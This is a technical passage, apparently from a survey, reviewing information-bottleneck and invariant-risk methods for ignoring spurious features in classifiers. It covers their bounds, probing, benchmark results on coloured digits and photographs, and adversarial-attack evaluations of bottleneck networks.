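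Training may also fail to reach the optimum. Korshunova and colleagues trained a VIB classifier on a toy problem with two features, one of which determines the label, and found that the classifier also relied on the weaker feature. They suggest stochastic gradient descent, the approximate objective and the competition between its two terms as possible causes.

Jaiswal and colleagues avoid the reference distribution. They compute the state as f(x) + S(x)ε, where f and S are computed by neural networks and the noise ε is a sum built from the encodings of other training inputs. In the limit of infinitely many inputs, the noise has the same distribution as the state, so I(Z;X) is exactly −E[log |det S(x)|]. Their implementation truncates the sum at the batch size, so the formula is only approximate in practice.

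### A reference distribution for each class

With a single bell-shaped reference, VIB charges extra for keeping the classes well apart, which a classifier needs to do. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, gives each class y its own learned reference b(z|y). The new penalty is

E[log p(z|x) − log b(z|y)] = I(Z;X|Y) + E[D(p(z|y) ‖ b(z|y))].

It is an upper bound on I(Z;X|Y), the information the state keeps about differences between inputs of the same class. Because the network computes Z from X alone, this equals I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y). Substituting it into the bottleneck objective shows that minimising H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X) is the same as minimising

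I(Z;X|Y) + γ H(Y|Z), with γ = 1/β − 1.

The exact optimum is therefore the same as before, including when it keeps the spurious feature. When the input determines the label, Fischer recommends γ = 1, which corresponds to β = ½.

The conditional version's advantage over VIB is in the bound. If a unit has one mean for cows and another for camels, and each class's reference distribution matches the unit's distribution for that class, the penalty is zero at any signal-to-noise ratio. The target value is also known in advance. With clean labels, a minimal sufficient state has I(Z;X|Y) = 0, whereas the ideal VIB penalty depends on I(X;Y). Fischer expects VIB to give a looser approximation in otherwise equivalent models. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) suggests that the reference's extra flexibility may explain why the conditional version did better in Fischer's experiments.

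The new bound can also be loose. In the implementation that Korshunova and colleagues describe, the encoder and the class references all have variance 1, and training adjusts only their means. The penalty is then half the squared distance between a photograph's mean and the mean of its class. Suppose a unit's mean is m on grass and −m on sand, and 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand. The average penalty is 0.18m² nats, so it falls from 4.2 bits to 2.3 bits when m falls from 4 to 3. The unit still identifies the background almost perfectly, so the true value of I(Z;X|Y) stays at 0.47 bits.

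At a match rate of 100%, a unit that records only the background can even have a penalty of zero.

### Variance and kernel substitutes

Ahuja and colleagues penalize variance in place of entropy, but variance can fall without any loss of information. Dividing a score by ten reduces its variance a hundredfold, yet without noise the smaller score still distinguishes the same inputs. When the penalty applies to the final score, as it does in their method, the cross-entropy loss discourages this shrinking because small scores mean unconfident predictions. If the penalty applied to a hidden layer instead, the next layer could undo the shrinking by multiplying the values by ten.

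Variance can also rank two scores in the opposite order from entropy. If shape and background are each coded as −1 or 1 and match in 90% of photographs, the shape alone has a variance of 1 and an entropy of one bit. The score 0.9 × shape + 0.1 × background classifies the photographs just as accurately, but has a lower variance (0.96) and a higher entropy (1.47 bits). According to Ahuja and colleagues' theorem on learning speed, the complete loss corrects the ranking in this two-bit example.

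Their trainable loss also uses the variance pooled over all environments, because the pooled entropy is never smaller than the average entropy within environments. In Deng and Jia's first counterexample, pooling makes the background's penalty nonzero, but it is still lower than the causal feature's (the pooled variance is 4 for the background and 5 for the causal feature).

#### Similarity instead of information

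Ma, Lewis and Kleijn (2019), in *The HSIC Bottleneck*, replace both mutual-information terms with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures dependence through similarities between examples. For a batch of m photographs, the matrix K_X holds the similarity of each pair of inputs and K_Z the similarity of each pair of states. With C as the matrix that subtracts the row or column averages,

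HSIC = tr(K_X C K_Z C) / (m − 1)².

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is large when photographs with similar inputs also have similar states. The similarity of two points at distance d is exp(−d²/2w²), where w is a chosen width. With this similarity measure, the population value of HSIC is zero exactly when the input and the state are independent. HSIC stays finite in a noiseless network, and its estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, in any number of dimensions. But HSIC has no interpretation in bits, so the bounds on nuisance information do not apply to it.

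If the width w is fixed, rescaling can also lower this penalty without removing information. Suppose a state is 1 on grass and −1 on sand, and w = 1. The similarity between a grass state and a sand state is 0.14. Shrinking the values to 0.1 and −0.1 raises the similarity to 0.98 and lowers HSIC by about 98%, although the state still records the background perfectly. Setting the width in proportion to the typical distance between states prevents this. Ma and colleagues use a normalised version of HSIC, which also largely prevents it if the stabilising constant in its formula is small enough.

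Because HSIC depends on the similarity between inputs, it can penalise small features too lightly. A watermark in the corner of a photograph changes few pixels, so it barely alters the distance between two photographs. A state that copies only the watermark can therefore have a very small HSIC with the input, even if the watermark predicts the label well. Its mutual information with the input would be one bit if half of the photographs had the watermark. A large green pasture changes many more pixels, so a state that copies it receives a larger HSIC penalty.

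Ma and colleagues report that their results depend on the width and the batch size. They tested ordinary image classification, so their experiments do not show whether the penalty removes a spurious feature. *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (Greenfeld and Shalit, 2019) instead uses the same measure to penalise dependence between the input and the prediction error, assuming that p(y|x) stays the same in the new environment. That assumption would fail if the input included a spurious feature that the label causes and whose link to the label changes in the new environment.

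### Measuring what remains

Since a low penalty need not mean that the background has gone, a practitioner has to look for it in the state. The usual tool is a probe, a second classifier that predicts the background from the state. One freezes the encoder, collects states for photographs with known backgrounds, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. The first step of the VIB derivation then gives a lower bound, now with the background B in place of the label:

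I(Z;B) ≥ H(B) − the probe's cross-entropy.

If grass and sand are equally common and the probe's cross-entropy on the held-out photographs is 0.6 bits, the state contains at least 0.4 bits about the background, apart from sampling error.

In the running example, a probe could predict the background with 90% accuracy even from a state that copies only the label. The useful quantity is therefore I(Z;B|Y), the information the state carries about the background beyond what the label gives. One can measure it by giving the probe both the label and the state, then comparing its cross-entropy with H(B|Y), which is 0.47 bits here. This correction is unnecessary for a nuisance. In the rotated-digit test of Jaiswal and colleagues, a probe recovered the angle from the state of a conditional VIB 38% of the time, well above chance, even though that method had used the angle labels during training to remove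 the angle.

A failed probe proves much less than a successful one, because probing only gives a lower bound on the information the state holds about the background. Suppose two units of the state are fair bits and the background is grass exactly when they differ. A linear probe does no better than chance, but a small nonlinear network would predict the background perfectly. A probe can also fail because it has too few training examples. Even an ideal probe's accuracy can miss information. If 90% of the photographs show grass, and the state divides them into two equal groups with 80% and 100% grass, the best guess is always "grass", so the accuracy stays at 90% even though the state holds 0.11 bits about the background. The probe's cross-entropy can reveal this information, so it is worth reporting alongside the accuracy.

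Evidence that the state omits the background has to come from an upper bound on how much information the state contains about it. Fischer's penalty provides one without background labels, because I(Z;B|Y) cannot exceed I(Z;X|Y). If the penalty is 0.05 bits on a large held-out sample, the state contains at most about 0.05 bits about the background beyond the label. This bound applies only to the kinds of photograph in the sample, and it does not help if the background and the label always match. If the penalty is 2 bits, the state could still record everything about a two-valued background.

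One could also estimate the mutual information directly. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) finds that neural estimators can be reliable when a few hidden variables account for the dependence, even with 500 observed dimensions and as few as 256 samples. Its procedure stops training early, repeats the estimate on subsets of the data to detect bias, and reports confidence intervals. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compares nearest-neighbour, classifier-based and generative estimators and finds that none is best in every case. Nearest-neighbour methods need little compute but often fail in high dimensions, and classifier-based ones perform poorly when the true mutual information is large.

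InfoNCE, a common classifier-based estimator of mutual information, cannot return more than the logarithm of its batch size. This limit is 7 bits for the batches of 128 that Abdelaleem and colleagues used, and an estimate of 20 bits would need a batch of about a million photographs. The limit affects estimates of I(Z;X) far more than estimates of I(Z;B). If the background B has only two possible values, I(Z;B) is at most one bit, so the limit does not matter.

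Probes and estimators can detect information about the background, but they don't show whether the predictor uses it. Testing this requires changing the background in the input and checking whether the prediction changes.

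## Experiments in which a spurious feature changes at test time

To test whether a predictor ignores a spurious feature, experimenters correlate a feature such as colour or background with the label in the training data and break the correlation in the test data. A predictor keeps its accuracy on the test data only if it uses the invariant features instead of the spurious one. Some experiments also include an oracle, the same model trained on data without the correlation. The oracle's score indicates how well the model could do from the invariant features alone.

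Most of these experiments compare four training methods: ERM, IRM, IB-ERM (ERM with an information penalty) and IB-IRM (IRM with the same penalty). Ahuja and colleagues report the widest set of results, using a penalty on variance to approximate the information penalty.

### The test data

The linear unit tests are three small synthetic problems for linear models. At test time, the experimenter shuffles the spurious features among the examples, so these features keep their usual values but lose their relation to the target.

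- Example 1 is a regression problem with partially informative features (PIIF). The causes determine the target, and the target determines the spurious features. The amount of noise differs between environments.
- Example 2 is the cow-and-camel problem with fully informative features (FIIF). The animal signal is a hundred times smaller than the background signal.
- Example 3 is a PIIF classification problem in which the label determines both groups of features. The class averages of the invariant group are the same everywhere, and those of the spurious group are different in each environment. The invariant features are therefore effects of the label, not causes.

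Coloured MNIST has two versions, and papers often use the same name for both. In the anti-causal version, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The experimenter flips 25% of the labels, then colours each image red or green according to the resulting label. The colour disagrees with that label in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Colour gives information about the label noise that the digit cannot, so this version is PIIF. A predictor that uses only the digit can reach 75% accuracy, while one that uses only colour reaches 85% in training and 10% at test. Guessing between the two classes gives 50%.

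The covariate-shift version has ten classes, one for each digit, and no label noise. Each digit has its own colour. In the first training environment, every image has the colour that matches its digit. In the second, 90% of images do and the rest have random colours, so at most about 2,000 of the 40,000 training images show a digit in the wrong colour. At test, all colours are random. The label depends only on the digit, so this version is FIIF. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

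Ahuja and colleagues also used two sets of photographs. In their version of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, each of ten kinds of object has its own background colour in 80% of the training images, and the test images have background colours that never appeared in training. Terra Incognita contains camera-trap photographs from four locations, three of which are used for training. It is the only one of these tests in which nobody added the correlation deliberately. Ahuja and colleagues class both sets as FIIF because they assume that the annotators did not need the background to label the images.

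### Results on the linear unit tests

The results below are averages over 50 random datasets, with standard deviations. Example 1 uses mean squared error, and the other two use the share of wrong answers.

| Test | Environments | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 (PIIF) | 3 | 13.36 ± 1.49 | 12.96 ± 1.30 | 11.15 ± 0.71 | 11.68 ± 0.90 | 10.42 ± 0.16 |
| Example 2 (FIIF) | 3 | 0.42 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.45 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
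| Example 2 (FIIF) | 6 | 0.37 ± 0.06 | 0.02 ± 0.05 | 0.46 ± 0.01 | 0.43 ± 0.11 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Example 3 (PIIF) | 3 | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.01 ± 0.00 |
| Example 3 (PIIF) | 6 | 0.33 ± 0.18 | 0.26 ± 0.20 | 0.14 ± 0.18 | 0.19 ± 0.19 | 0.01 ± 0.00 |

The information penalty nearly eliminates the error on Example 2, and IRM's penalty helps more on Example 1, which is consistent with the theorems. On Example 3 with three environments, every method except the oracle does about as well as guessing. With six environments, the results on Example 1 are uninformative because the extra environments have randomly chosen noise levels and the standard deviations (41 to 60) are far larger than the differences between methods.

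IB-IRM's error of 0.43 on Example 2 with six environments is surprising, because the theorem for this structure covers IB-IRM as well as IB-ERM. The exact solution should succeed, so the cause must be the trainable loss or the choice of penalty weights. The search tried 20 random settings for each method, and for IB-IRM it had to find good values for two penalty weights. This result weakens Ahuja and colleagues' case for using IB-IRM when the structure is unknown.

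The test in Example 2 shuffles the backgrounds but introduces no new ones, and every combination of animal and background occurs in training. A classifier with zero training error would therefore be right on almost every test example, even if it gave the background some weight. ERM gets 42% wrong because training stops long before it reaches such a classifier, probably because the animal signal is so small. So the test measures how quickly a method learns to use a weak feature, and leaves untested the more interesting claim that the penalty protects against backgrounds outside the training support.

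Deng and Jia found that adding a second linear layer in front of the linear classifier can solve the same problem without any penalty. The extra layer changes how gradient descent moves through the possible predictors without enlarging the set of them. ERM's error fell from 0.45 to 0.00 with three environments and from 0.46 to 0.00 with six. IB-IRM still had an error of 0.30 with six environments, with or without the extra layer. Deng and Jia attribute the change to the network's inductive bias and leave the explanation to future work.

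### Results on coloured digits and photographs

The next table gives test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations. "Settings chosen on" means the data that Ahuja and colleagues used to select the penalty weights.

| Test | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Settings chosen on | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate-shift digits (FIIF) | 60.3 ± 1.2 | 71.8 ± 0.7 | 61.5 ± 1.5 | 71.8 ± 0.7 | Training environments | 5 |
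| Anti-causal digits (PIIF) | 16.8 ± 0.8 | 50.2 ± 0.5 | 67.0 ± 1.7 | 67.7 ± 1.8 | Test environment | 30 |
| Terra Incognita (assumed FIIF) | 49.8 ± 4.4 | 56.4 ± 2.1 | 54.6 ± 1.3 | 54.1 ± 2.0 | Training locations | 3 |
| COCO (assumed FIIF) | 22.7 ± 1.0 | 31.7 ± 2.4 | 18.5 ± 10.2 | 25.1 ± 1.0 | Weights fixed at 1 | 4 |

On the covariate-shift digits, the penalty adds 11.5 percentage points, far more than the spread between runs. The oracle reaches 99.0%, however, so the penalty closes less than a third of the gap. Ahuja and colleagues write that IB-ERM "always performs well (close to oracle)" on FIIF tests, which is true of Example 2 but not of these digits.

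IB-ERM's 50.2% on the anti-causal digits is about what a network would score if it ignored the image and always gave the same answer. ERM scores lower, at 16.8%, only because it follows the colour, which is usually wrong at test. The improvement therefore shows that the heavily penalised network stopped using colour, but it doesn't show that the network used the digit instead. The selection method makes a network that ignores the image likely, because the experimenter picks the penalty weight that does best on test-environment data, where always giving the same answer beats relying on a reversed colour. IRM does learn from the digit, and adding the information penalty to it changes little.

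The COCO result is the best evidence here that the bottleneck penalty can help with backgrounds outside the training support. The 9-point gain is large compared with the spread and came without tuning the penalty weight. Accuracy is still low, at 31.7% for ten classes. IRM's standard deviation of 10.2 shows how unstable an untuned invariance penalty can be.

The evidence from Terra Incognita is much weaker. The 6.6-point gain comes from three runs at a single test location, and ERM alone varied by 4.4 points between runs. IRM without the information penalty came within 2 points of IB-ERM.

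In both digit tests, Ahuja and colleagues applied the variance penalty to the layer just before the output, where it worked better than at the output. A hidden layer's variance can fall without any loss of information, so a gain in accuracy does not show that the layer contains less information about colour.

### When the spurious feature is easier to encode

Deng and Jia based three synthetic tests on their counterexamples. The first modifies the cow-and-camel problem so that the background always matches the animal in training. In the second, the causal feature is the background plus noise. In the third, the label determines the background, and the causal feature separates the classes by a much wider margin than the background. In the last two tests, the background has lower entropy than the causal feature.

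The table shows the average error with three training environments. The first number in each cell is the error when Deng and Jia tried three settings per method, and the second is the error when they tried ten.

| Test | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background always matches | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.22 / 0.21 |
| Causal feature is background plus noise | 0.40 / 0.13 | 0.50 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
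| Label determines background | 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.43 | 0.11 / 0.01 |

In the third test, adding the information penalty to ordinary training (IB-ERM) raises the error from 0.18 to 0.50. Trying more settings does not help IB-ERM in the second or third test. The preference for the low-entropy feature therefore appears when a network trains with the variance penalty, as well as in exact solutions.

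The counterfactual method, CSIB, does best in both of these tests if it has enough settings to try, but it uses extra labels for altered inputs. With only three settings, its error in the third test varied widely (0.11 ± 0.20).

Deng and Jia's theorem implies only that some of IRM's optimal solutions use the background, so it is consistent with IRM's improvement from 0.50 to 0.00 in the second test. They chose the settings on 20 examples from the test environment, which favours settings that happen to find a better solution.

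The exact objective does not explain the gain in the first test. The background always matches the animal and has the same signal-to-noise ratio as the animal features. The two differ only in scale, which does not affect mutual information. IB-ERM's lower error must therefore come from how training with a variance penalty treats large and small inputs. When Deng and Jia rotated the inputs so that every coordinate mixed animal and background, IB-ERM's error was 0.41 with three settings and 0.09 with ten.

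Another experiment used the anti-causal digits, with 10,000 images per environment. CSIB reached 60.0 ± 1.3% accuracy and was the only method to do better than guessing. IB-IRM reached 43.8 ± 12.5% and IRM 20.4 ± 2.8%. ERM and IB-ERM both scored 9.9 ± 0.3%, almost exactly the accuracy of a predictor that uses only colour.

### The invariant information bottleneck

Li and colleagues tested their invariant information bottleneck, which combines a variational information penalty with a penalty on what the environment label adds to the prediction. On the covariate-shift digits it reached 74.2 ± 4.8% accuracy, compared with 71.8 ± 0.7% for IB-IRM. The 2.4-point difference is smaller than the 4.8-point spread in the invariant information bottleneck's results.

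The second test, Cross Lines, uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each class has its own pattern of coloured lines, which appears on half of its training images. Other patterns appear at random on the rest. The test images have no lines.

| Method | Accuracy on held-out training data (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.1 ± 0.1 | 65.6 ± 0.3 |
| IRM | 63.8 ± 0.3 | 42.7 ± 0.3 |
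| IB-ERM | 83.9 ± 0.1 | 69.7 ± 0.4 |
| IB-IRM | 81.6 ± 0.7 | 65.8 ± 0.8 |
| Invariant information bottleneck | 92.9 ± 0.3 | 71.0 ± 0.4 |

The full method beats ERM by 5.4 points. IB-ERM alone gains about 4 points over ERM, so most of the improvement does not require environment labels. Choosing between ERM and IB-ERM by accuracy on held-out training data would have favored ERM, although IB-ERM does better at test time.

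Li and colleagues also switched off each penalty in turn. Test accuracy was 69.5 ± 0.8% without the invariance penalty and 66.9 ± 0.3% without the information penalty. The paper reports the same accuracies and standard deviations for both the digits and Cross Lines. Two such different datasets are very unlikely to produce identical results, so at least one pair is probably a copying error, and it is unclear which dataset the numbers belong to.

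In a third test, every training image has a vertical line of the same brightness, and the brightness changes at test time. Li and colleagues report that their method loses less accuracy than the others as the change grows. Because the line's brightness is constant during training, it carries no information then, and the information penalty cannot directly remove it. Any benefit must come from a side effect of training, such as smaller weights or a noisy state.

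A broader comparison used DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and each domain in turn serves as the test set. The invariant information bottleneck had an average accuracy of 64.9%, compared with 63.2% for ERM and 64.0% for the best of the other methods. On Terra Incognita it scored 45.8 ± 1.4%, above ERM's 41.4 ± 1.4% but below the 48.7 ± 0.4% of Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images. On DomainBed's anti-causal digits, it scored 39.9%, slightly below IRM's 40.3%.

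Li and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck is better at removing spurious noise in large datasets. Their DomainBed comparison does not test the method without the information penalty, so the gain could equally come from the invariance term or from the noise in the state.

### How far the gains depend on tuning

The dependence structure determines whether an experimenter can choose the penalty weight without data from the test environment. In a PIIF problem such as the anti-causal digits, the wrong model scores better on held-out training data, because colour predicts the label better there than the digit does. When Ahuja and colleagues tuned on the training environments, every method, including IRM and IB-IRM, scored between 16% and 19% at test. Their 67% therefore required tuning on labelled data from the test environment, in an amount equal to about 5% of the 50,000 training images.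 They call this a limitation of all current approaches on this dataset.

In a FIIF problem, the right predictor is at least as accurate in training as any other, so choosing a model on held-out training data need not favor the wrong one. On the covariate-shift digits, IB-ERM scored 71.8% when tuned on training environments and 71.7% when tuned on the test environment. Not needing test-environment data for tuning is an advantage for the bottleneck in the setting it was designed for, although held-out data may still be too weak a test to distinguish two models that both fit almost perfectly.

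The experiments tried few small penalty weights. For the coloured digits, Ahuja and colleagues describe 25 evenly spaced weights between 0.1 and 18,000, which makes the second-smallest about 750. For IB-IRM they used five values per penalty, so the second-smallest was about 4,500. In the unit tests, half of the randomly drawn weights exceeded 0.9 and only about 2% were below 0.1. A light penalty therefore had little chance of being selected, and the results do not show how accuracy changes as the penalty gradually increases.

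Li and colleagues' method is also sensitive to β, the weight on information. On DomainBed's rotated digits, increasing β from 0.0001 to 0.001 reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 63.2% with a nonlinear classifier, and from 95.1% to 61.1% with a linear one. Changing the invariance weight from 1 to 100 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Nominally identical tests also give very different results in different papers.

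| Test | Paper | ERM (%) | IRM (%) | IB-ERM (%) | IB-IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate-shift digits | Ahuja and colleagues | 60.3 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Covariate-shift digits | Li and colleagues | 11.2 | 58.0 | 58.5 | 71.8 |
| Anti-causal digits | Ahuja and colleagues | 16.8 | 67.0 | 50.2 | 67.7 |
| Anti-causal digits | Deng and Jia | 9.9 | 20.4 | 9.9 | 43.8 |

IB-ERM beats ERM on the covariate-shift digits by 11.5 points in one paper and 47 in another. The margins differ mainly because the ERM baselines are 49 points apart. ERM evidently learned a good deal about the digits in the first paper but relied almost entirely on colour in the second. The two papers' IB-IRM scores and standard deviations match to the second decimal, so Li and colleagues probably copied the result. If so, their table compares it with baselines trained under different conditions.

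The selection data may explain part of the difference on the anti-causal digits. Deng and Jia's procedure measures accuracy on 20 test examples, which gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points when the true accuracy is 50%. Ahuja and colleagues had about 2,500 examples.

Problems of this kind motivated DomainBed. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* gave ERM and eight other methods the same tuning budget and found that carefully tuned ERM did as well on average as any of the others. With settings chosen on held-out data from the training domains, IRM averaged 51.8% on the anti-causal digits and ERM 52.0%. Choosing settings by leaving out one training domain at a time instead lowered IRM's average to 36.3%. These averages include the two easier environments as test sets, so they can't be compared with the scores in the table above.

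### Comparisons by other researchers

*Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations* (2023) independently tests both bottleneck methods on a toy task with 15 domains. Over three runs, ERM scored 44.0 ± 4.6%, IB-ERM 43.1 ± 1.9% and IB-IRM 45.4 ± 5.7%, so the penalty had no measurable effect. The paper's own method, which uses relations between domains, reached 77.5%. The task probably rewards adapting to each domain more than ignoring one spurious feature. If so, it is a poor test of the bottleneck's intended use.

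*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It compares versions of IRM by how well their predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, and interprets the results as support for adding the bottleneck. It argues that the bottleneck helps because low entropy leads the network to drop spurious features. Better calibration is only indirect evidence for this, because a penalty that makes a network less confident could improve calibration even if the network still uses spurious features.

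Other re-evaluations test IRM without the bottleneck. They are relevant because IB-IRM uses the same invariance penalty, and because they compare built-in correlations with natural ones. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) reports the following average accuracies.

| Dataset | Correlation | ERM (%) | IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-Object | Built in | 41.1 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Built in | 40.4 | 61.5 |
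| CelebA | Natural | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| VLCS | Natural | 63.2 | 62.7 |
| PACS | Natural | 70.0 | 68.9 |

IRM gains more than 20 points on both datasets with built-in correlations, but nothing beyond the noise on the natural ones. A DomainBed comparison in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) shows the same pattern. IRM beats ERM on coloured digits by 67.7% to 57.8%, but loses on Terra Incognita by 50.5% to 53.0% and on the seven-dataset average by 66.9% to 68.7%. But in Ahuja and colleagues' experiment at one location, IRM beat ERM on Terra Incognita by almost 5 points. The conflict between these two Terra Incognita results is a good reason not to rely on the similar gain they found for IB-ERM on that dataset.

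### From built-in correlations to natural ones

IRM does worse on natural data than on data with a built-in spurious correlation, partly because experimenters who build in the correlation can make the training environments as different as they like. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) varied this difference in text classification, building in the correlation in three ways: generating a feature from the label, adding a common cause, and selecting which examples to include. When the correlation was equally strong in both training environments, IRM reduced to ERM. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start discarding the misleading feature, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

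*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* reports a similar pattern on synthetic data. With 2,000 examples, IRM's accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 61% to 84% as the difference between environments increased from none to large, while ERM's improved by less.

IB-ERM does not use environment labels, so this explanation for IRM's failures does not apply to it directly. IB-ERM depends instead on having training examples in which the background does not match the label, and on the causal feature taking fewer bits to encode than the background. Experimenters control both conditions when they build in a correlation. Natural photographs could meet these conditions better or worse than constructed datasets do. Recording a detailed background in full takes many bits, which should favour the animal's shape, but a network needs only a summary of the background that predicts the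 label. Deng and Jia claim that high-dimensional backgrounds often provide such a summary. In support, they drew sets of random points with random labels, with as many points as dimensions, from 100 to 10,000. A linear classifier separated the two classes perfectly in all 100 runs at each size.

An experiment on tissue images also shows that a more invariant state need not give better predictions. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) trained several methods on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images from different hospitals. In all three runs of DeepCORAL, which aligns the distribution of the state across domains, the state became more invariant by the end of training, but the network did not generalise better. Most methods erred mainly because the state no longer separated healthy tissue from tumours at the new hospital. When the penalty was strong enough, some networks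 underfitted the training data. IRM was also hard to train, because its loss became undefined early on for many settings.

Built-in correlations therefore test more cleanly whether a method can stop using a particular feature. The experimenter knows whether the problem is FIIF or PIIF, changes only the colour or background, and can often calculate what a predictor would score from each feature alone, which is how we know that 50% on the anti-causal digits is no achievement. At a new camera-trap location, the scenery, light and mix of species all change together, so even a reliable gain in accuracy would not show that the network had learned to ignore the background, unless someone also replaced the background while keeping the animal the same.

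## Experiments with corrupted and attacked images

An experimenter can also alter the image itself while leaving the animal recognisable, either through random corruption or through an attack on a particular network. Early papers reported that the variational information bottleneck (VIB) made networks much harder to attack, but most of that advantage disappeared under stronger attacks. Under random corruption, the larger gains come from methods that combine the penalty with other training terms.

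### What a small pixel change tests

The experiments with coloured digits and new backgrounds tested whether a network relied on a large, visible feature that was no longer related to the label. Experiments with small pixel changes test whether the encoder is smooth, meaning that it maps similar images to similar states.

Mutual information does not measure smoothness. Suppose the input is a single number, uniform between 0 and 1. One state records whether the number is above 0.5, and another records whether its third decimal digit is odd. Both keep exactly one bit about the input, so they receive the same penalty. But adding 0.001 to the input changes the first state for one input in a thousand and the second state for every input.

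The penalty is also an average over training inputs, so it does little to constrain how the model encodes images that are rare or absent in training. Korshunova and colleagues cite this explanation for the weak robustness of the β-VAE, a related model that compresses and then reconstructs images. Tuning β is not enough to make the β-VAE robust unless something else forces its encoder to be smooth.

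Attacks also affect a network's output much more than random noise of the same size per pixel. For a linear score over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, with every weight of magnitude w, moving each pixel by ε in a random direction typically changes the score by about 28εw, because most of the effects cancel. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction changes it by 784εw. A network can therefore be accurate under random noise and still fail on every attacked image.

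Random noise is a nuisance in Achille and Soatto's sense because it is independent of the label. Their bound on nuisance information does not cover attacks, which are not nuisances because the attacker chooses them using the label and the network.

### The early claims and a stronger test

When Alemi and colleagues introduced VIB, they claimed that it improved resistance to attacks. In 2020, Fischer and Alemi made a stronger claim for the conditional entropy bottleneck, the version with a reference distribution for each class. Korshunova and colleagues recount that it outperformed adversarial training under two kinds of attack without losing ordinary accuracy. This was surprising because adversarial training, the standard defence, trains a network on attacked images, and these networks had never trained on any.

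Korshunova and colleagues, with Alemi as a co-author, tested both methods again in 2021. The simplest attack they used, the fast gradient sign attack, takes one step:

attacked image = x + ε sign(∇ₓ loss).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raises or lowers every pixel value by ε, whichever increases the loss according to the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted range after each one. An attacker can also restart PGD from several random points near the original image and keep the most damaging result.

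These attacks depend on a useful gradient. If a classifier first rounds each pixel to black or white, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack makes no progress, even though a slight change to a mid-grey pixel can flip it from black to white. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation. Noise inside a network can have a similar effect, because each random draw gives a different gradient. Since an attack can miss harmful changes that exist, accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

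#### Handwritten digits

On MNIST, VIB networks did much better than a plain network under the one-step attack. But the attack evidently missed changes that would have worked, because some VIB networks kept more than 10% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large can turn every image the same grey, which would reduce any classifier to guessing.

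Korshunova and colleagues then ran PGD with 40 steps and a limit of 0.2. As they increased the number of restarts, VIB's robust accuracy fell to zero. With a limit of 0.1, enough restarts made VIB less robust than the plain network.

#### Small colour photographs

On CIFAR-10, the usual test, PGD with 20 steps and one starting point, overestimated the robustness of the plain networks. Some of them outperformed an adversarially trained network with a published robust accuracy of 45.8% on this test. Under a stronger combination of attacks, with several loss functions, more steps and more restarts, every plain network scored zero.

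The conditional bottleneck's results under the stronger attacks varied widely between training runs that differed only in random seed. The best network scored 15.8%. Its loss was nearly flat around the plotted test images, which explains why gradient attacks had limited success.

The bottleneck may provide some protection on CIFAR-10, but 15.8% is the best result from many runs and is still an upper limit. Korshunova and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive on whether bottleneck networks are more robust than undefended ones. They could not explain the variation between seeds, and they suggest looking for settings in which training reliably reaches the more robust solutions.

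### A reliable feature and a fragile one

The toy problem in which VIB also relied on the weaker of two features is simple enough that VIB's solution can be compared with the exact optimum. The label is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, is uniform between 0 and 10 for label 1 and between −10 and 0 for label −1. The second feature, x₂, lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time.

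The sign of x₁ determines the label, so x₂ adds no information about the label once x₁ is known. This makes the invariant feature fully informative (FIIF), and the exact bottleneck keeps one bit, the sign of x₁. Storing the sign of x₂ as well would take another 0.47 bits. The feature x₁ is also much harder to attack than x₂. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 1 can flip the sign of x₁ in only 10% of examples, but can always give x₂ a value typical of the other class.

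The VIB classifier that Korshunova and colleagues trained used x₂ anyway, so an attacker could cause errors by adding 1 to x₂ or subtracting 1 from it. Accuracy on unaltered examples would barely reveal such a dependence. For example, a rule that predicts the sign of x₁ + 5x₂ is right on 97.5% of unaltered examples but on only 70% after this attack.

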